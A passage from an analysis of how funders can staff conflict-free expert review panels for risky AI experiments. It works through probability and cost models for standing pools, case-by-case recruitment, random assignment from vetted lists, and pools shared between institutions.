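The formula assumes that reviewers' conflicts of interest are independent of one another. This is unrealistic if one foundation or company pays for much of the research in all three fields. An applicant with a stake in that organisation's success may then have a conflict with most of the pool.

Suppose a quarter of applications come from groups that depend on such a foundation, and each pool member has a 15% chance of being free of conflicts for these applications and a 75% chance for the rest. The average is still 60% (0.25 × 15% + 0.75 × 75%). The table shows the probability of filling all three seats.

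| Situation | Three people per field | Eight people per field |
|---|---|---|
| Conflicts are independent | 52% | 96% |
| Applicant depends on the shared foundation | 2% | 20% |
| Applicant does not depend on it | 71% | 99% |
| Average with a shared foundation | 54% | 80% |

The larger pool now fails for one application in five instead of one in 25. The smaller pool's average hardly changes, because it already fails mainly for lack of people, and it does better than before when the foundation is not involved. But both pools fail for most or nearly all applicants who depend on the foundation.

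Simply adding people would be expensive, because the funder would need about 40 in each field to have a 96% chance of filling the seats for an applicant who depends on the foundation. It would do better to add a few experts from other countries or with other sources of funding. It should also test the pool against real organisations by asking, for example, who could serve if the applicant worked closely with OpenAI.

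#### Recruiting three reviewers

Now suppose the funder has no pool, 30% of the experts it invites accept, and 60% are free of conflicts. If accepting and being free of conflicts are independent, each invitation succeeds with probability 0.3 × 0.6 = 0.18. On average, the funder needs about 5.6 invitations (1 ÷ 0.18) to fill each seat and nearly 17 to fill all three.

If it sends one invitation per seat each week, one seat takes an average of 5.6 weeks to fill. The review has to wait until all three seats are filled. After *t* weeks, any one seat is still empty with probability 0.82ᵗ, so the probability that at least one of the three is empty is 1 − (1 − 0.82ᵗ)³. Summing this probability over all weeks from *t* = 0 gives an average wait of 9.7 weeks. About one review in ten would wait more than 17 weeks.

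The result depends heavily on the acceptance rate. The average wait would be about 35 weeks at the 8.6% rate that McGargill and colleagues found among strangers, and just over five weeks at the 53% they found after personal contact.

Filling a seat would also take longer if experts with conflicts were more likely to accept. Suppose 45% of experts with conflicts accept but only 20% of those without. The overall acceptance rate is still 30%, but only 12% of invitations produce a usable reviewer. Each seat takes about 8.3 invitations, and the average wait rises to 15 weeks.

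The funder could fill seats faster by sending three invitations per seat each week. With the original figures, the average wait would fall to about 3.6 weeks, and the average number of invitations would rise only from 17 to 20. But two people might accept the same seat, and the funder would have less time to stop sending invitations once it had found someone. For a sensitive application, the funder should keep the early invitations vague.

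#### When a pool pays for itself

Suppose a pool costs $60,000 a year to maintain plus $3,000 for each case, while recruitment costs $8,000 a case. For *n* cases a year, the costs are equal when:

60,000 + 3,000*n* = 8,000*n*

This gives *n* = 12. The table shows the total cost below, at and above that point.

| Cases a year | Pool | Recruitment |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | $69,000 | $24,000 |
| 12 | $96,000 | $96,000 |
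| 30 | $150,000 | $240,000 |

On cost alone, a funder with three cases a year would recruit reviewers case by case. But the pool might be worth the extra $45,000 if delays are a serious problem. If it could fill every seat immediately, it would save about 29 weeks of waiting across the three cases, at roughly $1,500 a week. That could be a good price for an urgent test of a model that people are already using, but a poor one for a project that could easily wait until the next term.

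### Three ways to combine them

A funder can keep a small pool and recruit only for the seats it cannot fill. Using the invented figures and assuming conflicts are independent, a pool of three people per field, or nine in total, would cut the average wait from 9.7 weeks to about three and provide most of the time savings. The shared foundation could still leave the funder searching for all three reviewers at once. The three designs below build on this idea.

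#### A standing core with consultants

The funder appoints a small permanent committee that includes experts in AI testing and security, and recruits a virologist for this application. If the permanent members are free to serve, the search takes 5.6 weeks on average because only one seat is empty. The permanent members also remember earlier decisions and can help the virologist understand what the committee needs to know.

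A staff member outside the committee should check everyone's conflicts of interest, including the consultant's. The chair may have suggested the consultant and so shouldn't do the check, even though that would be simpler. A core member with a conflict could answer factual questions in writing and then leave the case, and the funder would recruit a temporary replacement.

If every suitable virologist has a conflict of interest, the funder could ask two with opposing interests to answer the same factual questions. A biosecurity expert without a conflict would compare their answers and advise the committee. The funder should not substitute a general biologist for a virologist to meet an urgent deadline, and should delay or refuse the project if an important danger remains unexamined.

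The remaining weakness is the core's judgement. Its members may not realise they need a virologist, or they may overrule one. A list of subjects that always require a consultant would not cover a danger that nobody thought to include.

#### A vetted list with random assignment

The funder, or preferably an independent body, keeps a list of approved experts in each field. Staff remove anyone with a conflict of interest, ask the rest whether they are available, and draw one name and an alternate. Applicants can report a conflict that staff missed, but they cannot reject a reviewer just for being strict.

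In *Use of a 3-Round Modified Delphi Process to Support Rapid Peer Review*, Hays, Carneal and Kirman show how quickly a large list can produce candidates. Their company, SciPinion, has more than 32,000 registered experts. It announced a review's general topic without identifying the paper, and 152 people applied within 24 hours. Software chose five based on experience and publications. The five completed three rounds of review within a week and were paid $250 each.

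The company paid for this trial itself and ran only one review, so the trial is weak evidence of how the system would perform elsewhere. The software also picked the people with the best records instead of drawing lots. A funder could use a similar call to find qualified candidates and then choose among them at random. For dangerous research, the funder should invite only people it has already vetted, because an open call could attract someone who responds just to get access to the plan.

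With eight people per field and the invented probabilities, there is a 96% chance that all three fields have at least one eligible expert, but only a 76% chance that all three have at least two. If a field has none, the funder would have to recruit and vet new people before continuing.

Random assignment does not correct a biased list. If the body that compiles the list admits only people who think AI risks are exaggerated, every reviewer drawn will hold that view. Someone other than the list's managers should therefore check who is admitted or left out. Random assignment also cannot protect a reviewer from a company that might later refuse them access.

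#### A pool shared by several institutions

Funders or universities that share a pool can split its cost and find reviewers outside their own networks. Schneider and colleagues studied an exchange between nine medical research centres, which joined because they struggled to find local experts without conflicts of interest. A centre that needs a reviewer posts a summary of the application on a shared website. Staff at the other centres then invite suitable researchers from their own centres and pass on the names of those who agree.

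From January 2017 to May 2019, the exchange delivered 368 of the 412 reviews the centres requested. It needed about three invitations for each completed review, so its advantage was access to more people rather than to unusually willing ones. Of the 57 reviewers who answered a survey, 67% felt extremely qualified for their task and the rest felt somewhat qualified. These answers are encouraging, but reviewers may not know what they missed.

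For the virology application, staff at the applicants' own institution should not help find reviewers. The other institutions would suggest people, and the funder would do the final conflict check because it knows the whole application. Sending every member a summary of the application would reveal too much, so a central coordinator could tell them only what expertise is needed and collect lists of candidates' employers, funders and recent collaborators.

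If none of the members had an eligible expert, the coordinator would search outside the group, ideally in another country. The exchange failed to deliver 44 of the reviews its members requested, even though those were for ordinary medical grants. A shared pool for AI experiments would need a budget and a deadline for this outside search from the start.

Sharing also makes a pool affordable for institutions with few cases. Under the invented prices, a funder with three cases a year would pay $23,000 a case for its own pool. Four such funders sharing a pool would have 12 cases a year and pay $8,000 a case, the same as for recruitment. These figures leave out the cost of agreeing on common rules, which could be considerable.

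Two problems would remain. In the medical exchange, each centre gives reviewers its own instructions, so the same person might apply different standards to similar projects. All nine centres also receive money from the same NIH programme, which matters little when they review one another's small grants. But if everyone in a shared AI pool depended on one company or foundation, even a large pool could have nobody independent enough to judge a project that organisation badly wanted to go ahead.
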